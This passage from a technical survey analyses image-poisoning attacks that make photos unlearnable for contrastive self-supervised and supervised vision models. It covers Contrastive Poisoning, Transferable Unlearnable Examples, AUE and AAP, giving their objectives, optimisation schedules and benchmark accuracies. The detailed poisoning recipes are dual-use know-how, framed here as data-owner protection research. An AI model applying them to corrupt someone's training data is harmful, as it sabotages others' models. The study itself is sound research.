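if brightness is the only augmentation. Suppose the factors are 0.6 and 1.4 and the loss gradients at the two outputs are 2 and −1. The total is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, so the signed step raises the pixel value. An attacker who left out the brightness factors would get 2 − 1 = 1 and lower it.

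Greyscale conversion affects the noise more strongly. It gives red, green and blue positive weights, so when both views are grey, the gradients for the three input channels have the same sign, and the signed step moves all three channels by the same amount in the same direction. This changes the brightness, which survives the conversion. Grey views don't reinforce colour patterns like those in many supervised poisons in this way.

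A resized crop computes each output pixel as a weighted average of nearby input pixels, and the gradient returns to those pixels with the same weights. Pixels outside the crop receive no gradient from that view. Because the crops are random, optimising over thousands of steps favours noise that works at many positions and scales. Contrast adjustment mixes each pixel with the mean brightness of the image, so changing one pixel slightly affects every output pixel. Saturation and hue adjustments are also differentiable. He et al. wrote their own versions of these operations because Kornia, a library of differentiable image operations, processes images differently from the standard PyTorch pipeline.

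He and colleagues list this step on their project page as one of the attack's two key techniques. An ablation by Wang and colleagues also supports their claim, since contrastive augmentations made even a supervised error-minimising poison harmful to SimCLR.

### Gradients through the momentum encoder

In MoCo and BYOL, the momentum encoder processes one of the two views, and ordinary training sends no gradient through it. An attacker who reuses standard training code therefore gets a gradient for the noise from only the other view.

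Let q be the main encoder's output for one view of the perturbed image, and k the momentum encoder's output for its partner. Both depend on δ, so the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = \Big(\frac{\partial q}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} + \Big(\frac{\partial k}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k}$$

Standard code treats k as a constant and so drops the gradient term that passes through it. He et al. keep both terms and call this the dual-branch scheme. The scheme changes only the noise updates. The main encoder still learns by gradient descent, and the momentum encoder still keeps a moving average of the main encoder's weights.

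The CIFAR-10 experiments compared one branch with two, using sample-wise and class-wise noise made with MoCo and BYOL against SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL victims. Using both branches lowered victim accuracy in all twelve combinations, by about 7 to 20 points. With sample-wise BYOL noise, a BYOL victim reached 79.9% accuracy with one branch and 59.6% with two. The corresponding figures for MoCo were 74.8% and 55.1%.

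The scheme also helped against SimCLR, which has no momentum encoder. Sample-wise noise made with MoCo reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 65.9% with one branch and 54.9% with two. Omitting the term therefore seems to weaken the noise in general, not only against momentum methods.

### Results when the attacker knows the victim's method

In the main experiments, the attacker and the victim use the same contrastive method, both with a ResNet-18, and the attacker perturbs every training image. Victims train for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR and 200 on ImageNet-100. A clean probe then measures the encoder, with these results:

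| Dataset and victim | Clean (%) | Random noise (%) | Sample-wise (%) | Class-wise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8 | 90.4 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo v2 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2 | 90.7 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6 | 58.5 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo v2 | 65.2 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3 | 61.0 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
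| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3 | 67.5 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

Sample-wise noise lowers SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 46.9 points, while random noise of the same size lowers it by 1.4. On ImageNet-100, sample-wise noise lowers accuracy by only 21.1 points. The much larger images may not be the only reason for the smaller drop, because the batches were also smaller (128 instead of 512) and training was shorter.

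Wang and colleagues found that Contrastive Poisoning does about the same damage under a clean probe as under a poisoned one. They suggest that the noise disrupts the encoder, so that even clean images fail to activate useful features. In experiments by He and colleagues, the poisoned encoders also did badly on other, clean datasets.

Class-wise noise is the weaker form against SimCLR and MoCo on both CIFAR datasets. Against BYOL, it is slightly stronger than sample-wise noise.

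### Transfer between contrastive methods

A data owner usually can't know which method a scraper will use. He and colleagues therefore tried each CIFAR-10 poison on all three victims:

| Noise and attacker's method | SimCLR victim (%) | MoCo v2 victim (%) | BYOL victim (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise, SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Sample-wise, MoCo v2 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
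| Sample-wise, BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 65.1 |
| Class-wise, SimCLR | 68.0 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Class-wise, MoCo v2 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| Class-wise, BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 | 61.8 |

The sample-wise poison made with SimCLR has the lowest score in the table and also the two highest. A victim who switched from SimCLR to BYOL would recover 40 points. He et al. state on their poster that one poison attacks all the contrastive algorithms, which describes this poison poorly but fits class-wise noise much better, since each class-wise poison's scores stay within five points of each other across the three victims.

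He and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Sample-wise noise has far more values to adjust, so it can overfit to one algorithm. The class-wise noise from all three methods also has similar, chessboard-like patterns. Both reasons are plausible, though the evidence that the patterns are similar comes from looking at pictures of them.

Wang and colleagues repeated the transfer test with a poisoned probe and added SimSiam as a victim. Their SimCLR-made poison behaved much like the sample-wise one in the table, leaving SimCLR at 38.7% accuracy, MoCo at 69.3% and BYOL at 79.5%. The BYOL-made poison was the most effective overall on CIFAR-10, with no contrastive victim above 41.8%. On CIFAR-100, however, it left all four victims between 29.5% and 35.7%, while the MoCo-made poison held them all to 16.4% or less. A data owner therefore can't assume that BYOL always makes the most effective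 noise.

Class-wise noise also works against supervised victim models, reducing their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10% in tests by He and colleagues. The contrastive loss may contribute little to this effect, since even the random class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues harmed supervised training.

Results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with that reading. On CIFAR-10, the poisons made with SimCLR and MoCo left supervised accuracy at 94.5%, one point below the clean score, while the poison made with BYOL reduced it to 11.0%. Their study focuses on sample-wise attacks, but this BYOL poison behaves like class-wise noise in that it transfers evenly and strongly affects supervised training. On CIFAR-100, the BYOL poison left supervised accuracy at 74.7%, close to the clean 77.4%, so the BYOL poisons for the two datasets may have had different forms.

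### Are momentum methods harder to poison?

He et al. conclude that methods with a momentum encoder are more robust. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack on each method leaves SimCLR at 44.9% accuracy, MoCo at about 55% and BYOL at 56.9%. They attribute the difference to an extra constraint that the momentum encoder puts on the noise. SimCLR encodes both views with one network, while MoCo and BYOL use two different networks, so the noise has to make the features match across networks.

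The size of that difference depends on the momentum setting. With m at 0.99, as in their MoCo experiments, the momentum encoder averages the main encoder's weights over roughly the last 100 steps, or about one epoch on CIFAR-10. BYOL's 0.999 extends this to about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs. Noise made with SimCLR was never optimised across such a gap, which could explain why it does even worse against BYOL than against MoCo.

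The SimSiam result from Wang and colleagues is good evidence for this explanation. SimSiam is close to BYOL without the momentum encoder, and neither method uses negatives. The poison made with SimCLR left SimSiam at 29.2% and BYOL at 79.5%, so the absence of negatives can't be what protects BYOL. The momentum encoder is the most obvious remaining difference.

But the protection mostly disappears when the attacker also uses a momentum encoder or makes class-wise noise. BYOL has the lowest accuracy of the three victims under every class-wise poison in the transfer table. On CIFAR-100, the matched sample-wise attack leaves MoCo only 1.9 points above SimCLR. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, MoCo did worse than SimCLR under both the MoCo-made poison (47.9% against 53.7%) and the BYOL-made one (32.7% against 39.3%). The evidence supports the claim that a momentum encoder protects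 well against sample-wise noise made without one, which is narrower than the claim He and colleagues make. A cleaner test would vary m while keeping the rest of the victim's method fixed.

### The need for labels

The class-wise form of Contrastive Poisoning groups images by label before each noise step, and He and colleagues acknowledge this need for labels as a limitation. Wang and colleagues describe Contrastive Poisoning as needing no labels, but this is true only of the sample-wise form.

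Labels add little if the data owner is only concerned about contrastive training. The best unlabelled choice in the transfer table is sample-wise noise made with BYOL, which holds every victim to 65.1% accuracy or less. The best class-wise poison, which needs labels, holds them to 61.8%, only 3.3 points lower. Labels matter much more if the scraper might also use supervised training, since the sample-wise noise that Wang and colleagues made with SimCLR had almost no effect on supervised training.

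## Attack experiments: perturbations meant to defeat both supervised and contrastive training

A scraper who has labels doesn't need to choose a training method in advance. Labels are often easy to get: Wang and colleagues point out that a scraper can download images from known accounts, and that someone who steals a commercial dataset can annotate it. Such a victim can try both kinds of training and keep the better model, so Wang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as minimising worst-case accuracy:

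$$\min_{\delta}\;\max\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{SL}}(\delta),\;\mathrm{acc}_{\text{CL}}(\delta)\big)$$

The two terms are the accuracy of the supervised model and the accuracy of the contrastive encoder with its linear probe. If there are more candidate methods, the maximum is taken over all of them.

Worst-case accuracy assumes that the victim can tell which model is better. Both models may do well on held-out poisoned images, so the victim needs some clean labelled images to compare them. A victim with enough of those could also train the linear layer on them. Worst-case accuracy is therefore somewhat inconsistent with a poisoned probe, which assumes that the victim has no clean images.

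An attacker can't minimise worst-case accuracy directly, because every evaluation would require several full training runs, so the attacks below solve easier problems. Transferable Unlearnable Examples and Transferable Poisoning add a supervised component to contrastive noise. AUE and AAP adapt the two supervised methods, and Imperfect Restoration Poisoning filters the images without training a network.

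### Transferable Unlearnable Examples

The synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues is linearly separable by class, but it is drawn at random, so an attacker can't optimise it together with another objective. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) turned separability into a term that gradient descent can minimise and added it to the Contrastive Poisoning objective.

For each class k, let the centroid be the average of the class's perturbations, and let σ_k be their average distance from it. Let d_ij be the distance between the centroids of classes i and j. With M classes, the separability term is

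$$\mathcal{L}_{S} = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d_{i,j}}$$

If the perturbations of two classes lie on average 2 units from their class centroids, and the centroids are 8 units apart, the ratio is (2 + 2)/8, or 0.5. Halving the spread or doubling the separation reduces it to 0.25. The term reaches its minimum of 0 when every image in a class has the same perturbation, so it pulls sample-wise noise towards class-wise noise. The contrastive loss works against this by rewarding patterns that differ between images. Ren and colleagues see both effects in pictures of the finished noise, which has a pattern common to each class and details specific to each image.

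The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta(T_1(x_i+\delta_i)),\,f_\theta(T_2(x_i+\delta_i))\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S$$

where T₁ and T₂ are random augmentations and λ sets the weight of the separability term. The attacker alternates between training the encoder on the contrastive loss alone and updating the perturbations to lower both terms. Only the second step uses labels. In the SimCLR version, the encoder trains for just 40 epochs, but the attacker updates all the perturbations after every fifth of an epoch, with 20 signed steps each time. That adds up to about 4,000 steps per image.

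Ren and colleagues compared this attack with Contrastive Poisoning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18. In their introduction, the victim fine-tunes on the perturbed images, which suggests a poisoned probe. In each row of the table, the victim uses the same contrastive method as the attacker:

| Dataset and contrastive method | Supervised, Contrastive Poisoning (%) | Supervised, Transferable Unlearnable Examples (%) | Contrastive, Contrastive Poisoning (%) | Contrastive, Transferable Unlearnable Examples (%) |
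|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 92.9 | 10.7 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 92.6 | 10.1 | 44.2 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 93.5 | 10.0 | 30.4 | 35.6 |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 72.2 | 0.8 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 71.6 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100, SimSiam | 71.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The extra term reduces supervised accuracy to about chance. It also weakens the attack on contrastive training by about 5 points for SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10 and by 19 points for MoCo.

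The attacker and victim always use the same contrastive method in these results, so they don't cover a scraper who picks a different one. Wang and colleagues tested that case on CIFAR-10. Noise made with SimCLR left MoCo at 71.2% accuracy and BYOL at 79.5%, while noise made with MoCo left no victim above 60.1%. The separability term makes the noise effective against supervised training, but it doesn't fix the poor transfer between contrastive methods that Contrastive Poisoning already had.

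The separability term depends on the noise and labels but not on the images, so the noise can be reused on other images. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the perturbations among images of the same class, supervised accuracy rose from 15.9% to 30.7% under ordinary error-minimising noise but stayed near 10% under the noise they made with SimCLR. They also added noise made for CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Supervised accuracy there was 9.8% with their noise and 27.6% with error-minimising noise.

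If the new dataset has more images or classes than the old one, the attacker can mix pairs of existing perturbations to create more. In the conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues give the formula as αδ_i + (1 − α)δ_j. Mixing two perturbations from the same class produces more noise for that class, and mixing perturbations from two classes produces noise for a new class. All of these reuse tests used victim models trained with supervised learning. The contrastive part of the noise may transfer less well, since the attacker optimised it for particular images.

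### Transferable Poisoning

Liu and colleagues tried to improve transfer between contrastive methods as well as transfer to supervised training. For the contrastive half of their attack, they dropped the loss of any single method and used alignment and uniformity directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}^{a}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}^{b}\big)$$

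Here a and b are the two views, and λ is 1 by default. Liu and colleagues argue that good contrastive features are aligned and spread out no matter which method produces them. Noise made with this loss transferred better between contrastive methods than noise made with SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL.

The supervised half is the error-minimising recipe. Both halves use one backbone, meaning all the network's layers except the last, and each half has its own final layer. An epoch has four stages, each of which passes over the whole dataset:

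1. Train the backbone and the contrastive layer on the perturbed images.
2. Freeze the network and move each perturbation five signed steps towards a lower contrastive loss.
3. Train the backbone and the classification layer with labels.
4. Freeze the network again and move each perturbation five signed steps towards a lower classification loss.

After 300 epochs, each perturbation has received 3,000 steps, half of them under each loss. Liu and colleagues justify the alternation by saying that a freshly updated model tends to have the highest accuracy on the poisoned data, so optimising against it approximates the worst case. This argument is loose, because the noise steps only lower the loss on perturbed images and never measure accuracy on clean ones. The better support comes from comparisons with other ways of combining the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10:

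| Way of combining | Supervised (%) | Supervised contrastive (%) | SimCLR (%) | BYOL (%) | Highest of six victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished poisons, half the budget each | 16.0 | 92.1 | 63.7 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| Two full-strength poisons, added and clipped | 16.5 | 90.3 | 47.3 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| Alternation, two separate networks | 17.7 | 84.1 | 50.5 | 58.2 | 84.1 |
| Two networks, adversarial supervised noise | 6.0 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
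| Alternation, shared backbone | 37.3 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 38.6 | 41.7 |

The other two victims are MoCo and SimSiam. Adding two finished poisons together leaves supervised contrastive learning and BYOL with almost their clean accuracy, so the attack fails. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise made on one network acts like random noise when added to a poison made on an unrelated network.

Compared with alternation without a shared backbone, sharing the backbone lowers the accuracy of supervised contrastive learning by 42 points, BYOL by 20 and SimCLR by 15. But it raises supervised accuracy by 20 points, to 37.3%, while plain error-minimising noise allows only 18.5% in the same study. The shared backbone therefore protects less against supervised training but more evenly across methods, which is better when the victim picks the best of several models.

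Giving the contrastive loss five noise steps for every three supervised ones slightly weakened the attack, even against contrastive victims. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 38.6%. Liu and colleagues explain that a linear probe is itself a supervised learner, so noise that misleads supervised training also helps the attack at that stage.

Their main tests cover all six victims, with a linear layer trained on poisoned data. The highest accuracy, with the best clean accuracy in parentheses, was 41.7% on CIFAR-10 (94.8%), 16.5% on CIFAR-100 (75.6%), 4.6% on Tiny-ImageNet (63.1%) and 9.3% on Mini-ImageNet (75.4%). These results are for the 2024 version of the attack. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version, which paired contrastive noise with adversarial noise, and the worst case for the attack was 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

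### AUE and AAP

Wang and colleagues approached the problem from the supervised side. They found that a classifier trained with contrastive-strength augmentations also lowers InfoNCE as it learns, so they left the contrastive loss out of noise generation altogether. Augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) are error-minimising noise with a random contrastive augmentation π inside the loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\,\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}(\pi(x+\delta),\,y;\,f)\big]$$

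In each of 60 epochs, the attacker trains the classifier f for one pass over the perturbed images, then updates each perturbation with five signed gradient steps. At each step, the attacker samples a new augmentation and backpropagates through it. Each perturbation therefore gets 300 steps, a tenth as many as in Transferable Poisoning.

Augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) changes the error-maximising recipe in the same way. The attacker trains a classifier f* on clean, strongly augmented images for 40 epochs and freezes it. The targeted version then moves each image towards the next class in the list:

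$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SL}}(\pi(x+\delta),\,y+1;\,f^{*})\big]$$

The targeted and untargeted versions both use 250 steps of 0.08/255, each a tenth the size of an AUE step.

A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls the crop, colour change and greyscale together. Stronger augmentation makes the attack more effective against SimCLR but slightly raises supervised accuracy, and very strong augmentation can make the noise hard to optimise on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues chose 0.6 for AUE and 0.4 for AAP on CIFAR-10, and 1.0 for AUE and 0.8 for AAP on the other datasets.

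The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. The poster by Wang and colleagues gives the same objectives, and in the conference abstract by Wang and colleagues they still claim the best worst-case results at lower cost. The preprint of February 2024 contains these detailed scores, all with a poisoned probe:

| Dataset and attack | Supervised (%) | SimCLR (%) | MoCo (%) | BYOL (%) | SimSiam (%) |
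|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted AAP | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted AAP | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-100, AUE | 6.9 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted AAP | 7.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet, AUE | 8.7 | 15.0 | 20.4 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, targeted AAP | 29.8 | 43.8 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.8 |
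| ImageNet-100, AUE | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-100, targeted AAP | 14.4 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 24.8 | 16.6 |

AUE's worst case on CIFAR-10 is 58.2%, although the preprint gives 58.6%. Both figures are worse than those of several older attacks in the same study: 41.8% for BYOL-made Contrastive Poisoning, 42.8% for self-ensemble protection and 44.0% for ordinary untargeted adversarial noise. Targeted AAP is about level with these older attacks at 43.3%, so the claim to the best result on CIFAR-10 depends on untargeted AAP. Wang and colleagues made that version only for CIFAR-10 because generating untargeted adversarial noise is unstable.

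AUE does better on datasets with more classes or larger images. On CIFAR-100, its worst case is 3 points below that of MoCo-made Transferable Unlearnable Examples, the best earlier attack in that test. The lead grows to 13 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 28 on Mini-ImageNet. Its most impressive score is 7.5% on ImageNet-100, where clean accuracy ranges from 61.8% to 77.8%, but that comparison includes no earlier attack. Liu and colleagues found AUE far weaker on CIFAR-100, with a worst case of 63.2%, so its strength may depend heavily on the set-up.

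All of these scores also depend on training the linear probe on poisoned images. When Wang and colleagues trained the probe on clean images instead, SimCLR recovered much of the accuracy it had lost to AUE and AAP, but little of what it had lost to Transferable Unlearnable Examples. A data owner who expects the scraper to have some clean labelled images should therefore be cautious about relying on AUE, even though its ImageNet-100 result looks strong.

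Both attacks did work on two training methods that combine labels with strong augmentation. Without poisoning, both methods reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Supervised contrastive learning fell to 31.5% under AUE and 24.7% under targeted AAP. FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, fell to 30.0% under AUE and 18.7% under targeted AAP.

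### Imperfect Restoration Poisoning

Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, builds on CUDA, which blurs each class with its own random filter. A larger filter makes CUDA more harmful but also makes the images visibly blurry. The newer attack partly reverses the blur and leaves behind a subtler trace of the filter. It has three steps:

1. **Blur the class.** Draw a random CUDA filter R_c for class c and apply it to all the images in that class.
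2. **Fit a restoring filter.** For every pixel, take the surrounding patch of the blurred image and fit one set of weights that best predicts the original pixel across the whole class.
3. **Apply both filters.** Reshape the weights into a second filter A_c, combine it with R_c, and release the images filtered by the combination.

The second step is an ordinary least-squares regression. If y_ij is an original pixel in image i and η_ij is the blurred patch around it, written as a vector, the weights are

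$$\hat{\alpha}_c = \arg\min_{\alpha}\sum_i\sum_j \big(y_{ij}-\alpha^{\top}\eta_{ij}\big)^2$$

The regression can't exactly undo the blur because it uses too little of the image. With a 3-by-3 filter, each blurred patch has 9 values that depend on 25 original pixels. With the 9-by-9 filters used for ImageNet-100, each patch has 81 values that depend on 289 pixels. Huang, Styborski and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the filter, the restoration must fail on some patches. The proof doesn't show how large the errors are, or that they will harm a model.

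The combined filter has a tall peak surrounded by irregular ripples. The peak keeps the picture recognisable. The ripples differ between classes and add fine detail that a network can use to identify the class, whereas CUDA's blur mostly affects the image at a coarser scale. As with CUDA, cropping doesn't remove the filter's effect.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the filtered images scored 10.4% with supervision and 43.2% with SimCLR. With CUDA, SimCLR still scored 66.6%. On ImageNet-100, supervised accuracy was 2.0%, and the contrastive models scored 9.3% with SimCLR, 7.8% with SimSiam, 10.6% with MoCo v3 and 11.6% with BYOL. When trained on clean images, these contrastive models scored between 70.7% and 75.5%. SimCLR was the only contrastive method tested on CIFAR-10, so another might score higher than 43.2%.

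Huang, Styborski and colleagues say only that their probe is consistent with Contrastive Poisoning. Taken literally, this means they used a clean probe, which would make their results more impressive than similar scores for AUE, but the description is too brief to be sure.

They also tested whether the attack works only because combining two filters gives a larger one. A second random blur or a random sharpening filter produces a combined filter of the same size. On ImageNet-100, both alternatives harmed contrastive training slightly more than CUDA did but less than the fitted filter did, so the regression contributes something beyond size.

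Comparisons with the additive attacks are less straightforward, because Imperfect Restoration Poisoning has no 8/255 limit on pixel changes. Image-quality scores give some idea of how visible the changes are. The table gives the ImageNet-100 averages:

| Quality measure | Better scores are | Clean images | CUDA | Imperfect Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM, structural similarity to the original | higher | – | 0.561 | 0.775 |
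| MS-SSIM, the same at several scales | higher | – | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| LPIPS, distance from the original in a network's features | lower | – | 0.272 | 0.142 |
| CLIP-IQA, quality without a reference image | higher | 0.787 | 0.528 | 0.706 |
| BRISQUE, naturalness without a reference image | lower | 16.6 | 29.6 | 17.3 |

The new attack damages images less than CUDA by every measure. Its BRISQUE score is close to that of clean images, but a structural similarity of 0.775 is still a considerable change. The comparison omits additive noise limited to 8/255, so it can't show whether a data owner would find the filtered images more or less acceptable than those produced by an attack such as AUE.

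### Generation cost

A platform that receives new photographs every day has to perturb them quickly, which is hard if the noise takes days to compute. Two studies timed attacks on CIFAR-sized datasets:

| Attack | Wang and colleagues, one RTX 3090 (hours) | Liu and colleagues, DGX A100 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Poisoning | 48 (SimCLR) | 39.4 (BYOL) |
| Transferable Poisoning | 16 (earlier version) | 15.6 |
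| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 8.5 (MoCo) | 2.2 (SimCLR) |
| AUE | 2.7 | – |
| AAP | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial poisoning | – | 0.6 |
| Error-minimising noise | – | 0.2 |

AUE is about 18 times as fast as Contrastive Poisoning on the same graphics card. It also needs less memory, because it can use batches of 128 images while contrastive losses usually need at least 512. On ImageNet-100, Wang and colleagues needed 12 hours for AUE and 10 for AAP on a single A800 card.

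Most of this speed probably comes from a shorter schedule. With the sample-wise settings of He and colleagues, Contrastive Poisoning makes about 600 passes over the data to train the encoder and 3,000 to update the noise. Each pass encodes two views of every image, for a total of about 7,200 views per image. AUE makes 60 training passes and 300 noise passes with one view each, for a total of 360. This twentyfold difference is close to the measured one. The schedule accounts for a factor of ten and the second view for a factor of two.

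This count doesn't explain every timing, though. The published schedule for SimCLR-based Transferable Unlearnable Examples implies about 8,000 views per image, yet Liu and colleagues recorded only 2.2 hours, so they may have used a shorter schedule. A useful experiment would give Contrastive Poisoning and AUE the same compute and compare the damage. The existing timings show that AUE is faster as published, but not that a contrastive loss has to be slow.

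Another way to reduce computation is to train a network that produces noise for any new image. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained such a generator in 32.1 hours on four RTX 4090 cards. After that, a new image needs one pass through the network, with no further optimisation.

The generator is meant to protect images from many computer vision tasks at once. During training, it takes a trial step against a model for one task, and the resulting noise is then tested on a model for a different task. This feedback discourages noise that works only on the first task. On scene recognition, a task the generator hadn't trained on, the victim's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 45.2%, or to 33.0% when the generator trained on a more varied mix of tasks. CUDA left it at 68.1%. The other victims performed tasks such as segmentation, object detection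 and filling in missing parts of images. None of these experiments tested a contrastive encoder, so the generator's fast protection may not extend to contrastive training.

### The choice of candidate methods

Worst-case accuracy depends on which methods the victim tries. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, untargeted AAP left supervised training and the four unlabelled methods at 41.6% accuracy or less on CIFAR-10. Adding supervised contrastive learning raised the worst case to 54.5%. For Transferable Poisoning, the same addition raised it from 38.6% to 41.7%. A worst-case score is therefore only a lower bound on the accuracy a victim could achieve, because an untested method might do better.

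The scraper's choice of labels is another source of uncertainty. Every attack described here except the cross-task generator uses the data owner's class labels to make the noise, but a scraper may sort the images into different classes. Photographs labelled by person, for example, could be used to train a model to recognise age. Contrastive pretraining wouldn't change, but the supervised part of the noise would no longer match the scraper's labels.

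Unlearnable Clusters, a 2023 attack, perturbs clusters of images instead of labelled classes so that the noise can still work if a scraper relabels the images. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both discuss it as related work but leave it out of their tables of results on contrastively trained models. Those tables use only the owner's labels, so they don't show how well noise designed to defeat both supervised and contrastive training works after relabelling.

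## Theory and diagnostic measurements: how the perturbations mislead the encoder

Accuracy scores measure how badly a poisoned encoder performs, but not what it has learned. The usual explanation for the poor performance is that each perturbation acts as a faint code for its image, and the encoder takes a shortcut by matching views using that code instead of what the picture shows. A simple calculation shows that the code needs to carry very little information.

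### How many bits a shortcut needs

InfoNCE trains the encoder to identify which other view in the batch comes from the same image. A batch of 512 images has 1,024 views, two per image, so each view has 1,023 candidates, one of which is its partner. Picking one of 1,023 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 1,023, or about 10 bits, the information in ten yes-or-no answers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker can raise or lower each one. Ten patterns, each either added to the image or subtracted from it, give 1,024 different codes, enough for every image in the batch to have its own.

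Even fewer bits achieve most of the possible reduction in loss. At SimCLR's temperature of 0.5, an encoder that can't tell the candidates apart has a loss of log 1,023, or 6.93. An encoder that gives partners a similarity of 1 and all other pairs a similarity of 0 has a loss of log(1 + 1,022e⁻²), about 4.94, which is close to the lowest possible. If the encoder reads only a random five-bit code, which has 32 possible values, about 32 negatives look identical to the partner and the loss is about 5.12. Five bits provide about nine-tenths of the possible reduction, so learning what the picture shows could lower the loss only slightly further.

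The same arithmetic may explain why class-wise noise is the weaker form against SimCLR. Ten patterns carry at most 3.3 bits, which provide about three-quarters of the reduction, so the encoder still gains from telling images of the same class apart. BYOL has no negatives and gains nothing from telling them apart, and class-wise noise is the stronger form against it. But the explanation doesn't fit every result from He and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, class-wise noise can carry 6.6 bits, so its effect should be closer to that of sample-wise noise. With SimCLR it is, causing 66% of the sample-wise drop in accuracy, compared with 51% on CIFAR-10. With MoCo, the share is lower on CIFAR-100, at 54% compared with 81% on CIFAR-10.

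The encoder also has to be able to read a code in both views. Random noise gives every image its own pattern and holds far more than 10 bits, yet it barely affected SimCLR. This is probably because resizing a crop blurs the noise and two crops often contain different parts of it.

### Experiments with competing features

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) provide independent evidence in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* that a few bits are enough to mislead the encoder. They added channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue, and filled them with a random integer in binary, repeated at every pixel. The augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image carried the same integer. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and MoCo's stored negatives didn't prevent this, and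 a preliminary test with BYOL gave a similar result. The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its input.

Chen, Luo and Li attribute the effect to saturation. The part of the loss that spreads features apart stops improving after a few bits, and using more bits requires exponentially larger batches. They estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

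These bits are a much easier shortcut for the encoder to learn than a poison, because augmentations don't change them and they aren't subject to the attacker's pixel limit of 8/255. The experiment shows what contrastive training does with a readable code, but it doesn't show that an attacker can hide one within that limit.

Two further experiments added the competing feature before augmentation. In the first, Chen, Luo and Li overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. As they used more distinct digits, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. In the second, they placed two digits on one canvas, kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other from that size to 80 by 80. At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. Supervised training was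 almost unaffected in both experiments, probably because its labels described the feature that SimCLR neglected.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that the loss allows this kind of suppression. Their model generates each image from several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and assumes infinitely many negatives. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes. For any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that separates its values perfectly, and both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. If the noise is one feature and the picture's content is another, an encoder whose output depends only on the noise can therefore minimize the loss, although real perturbations don't meet these assumptions exactly.

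Lower loss can also accompany worse features in practice. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied independently in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture.

### Clean images in a poisoned encoder

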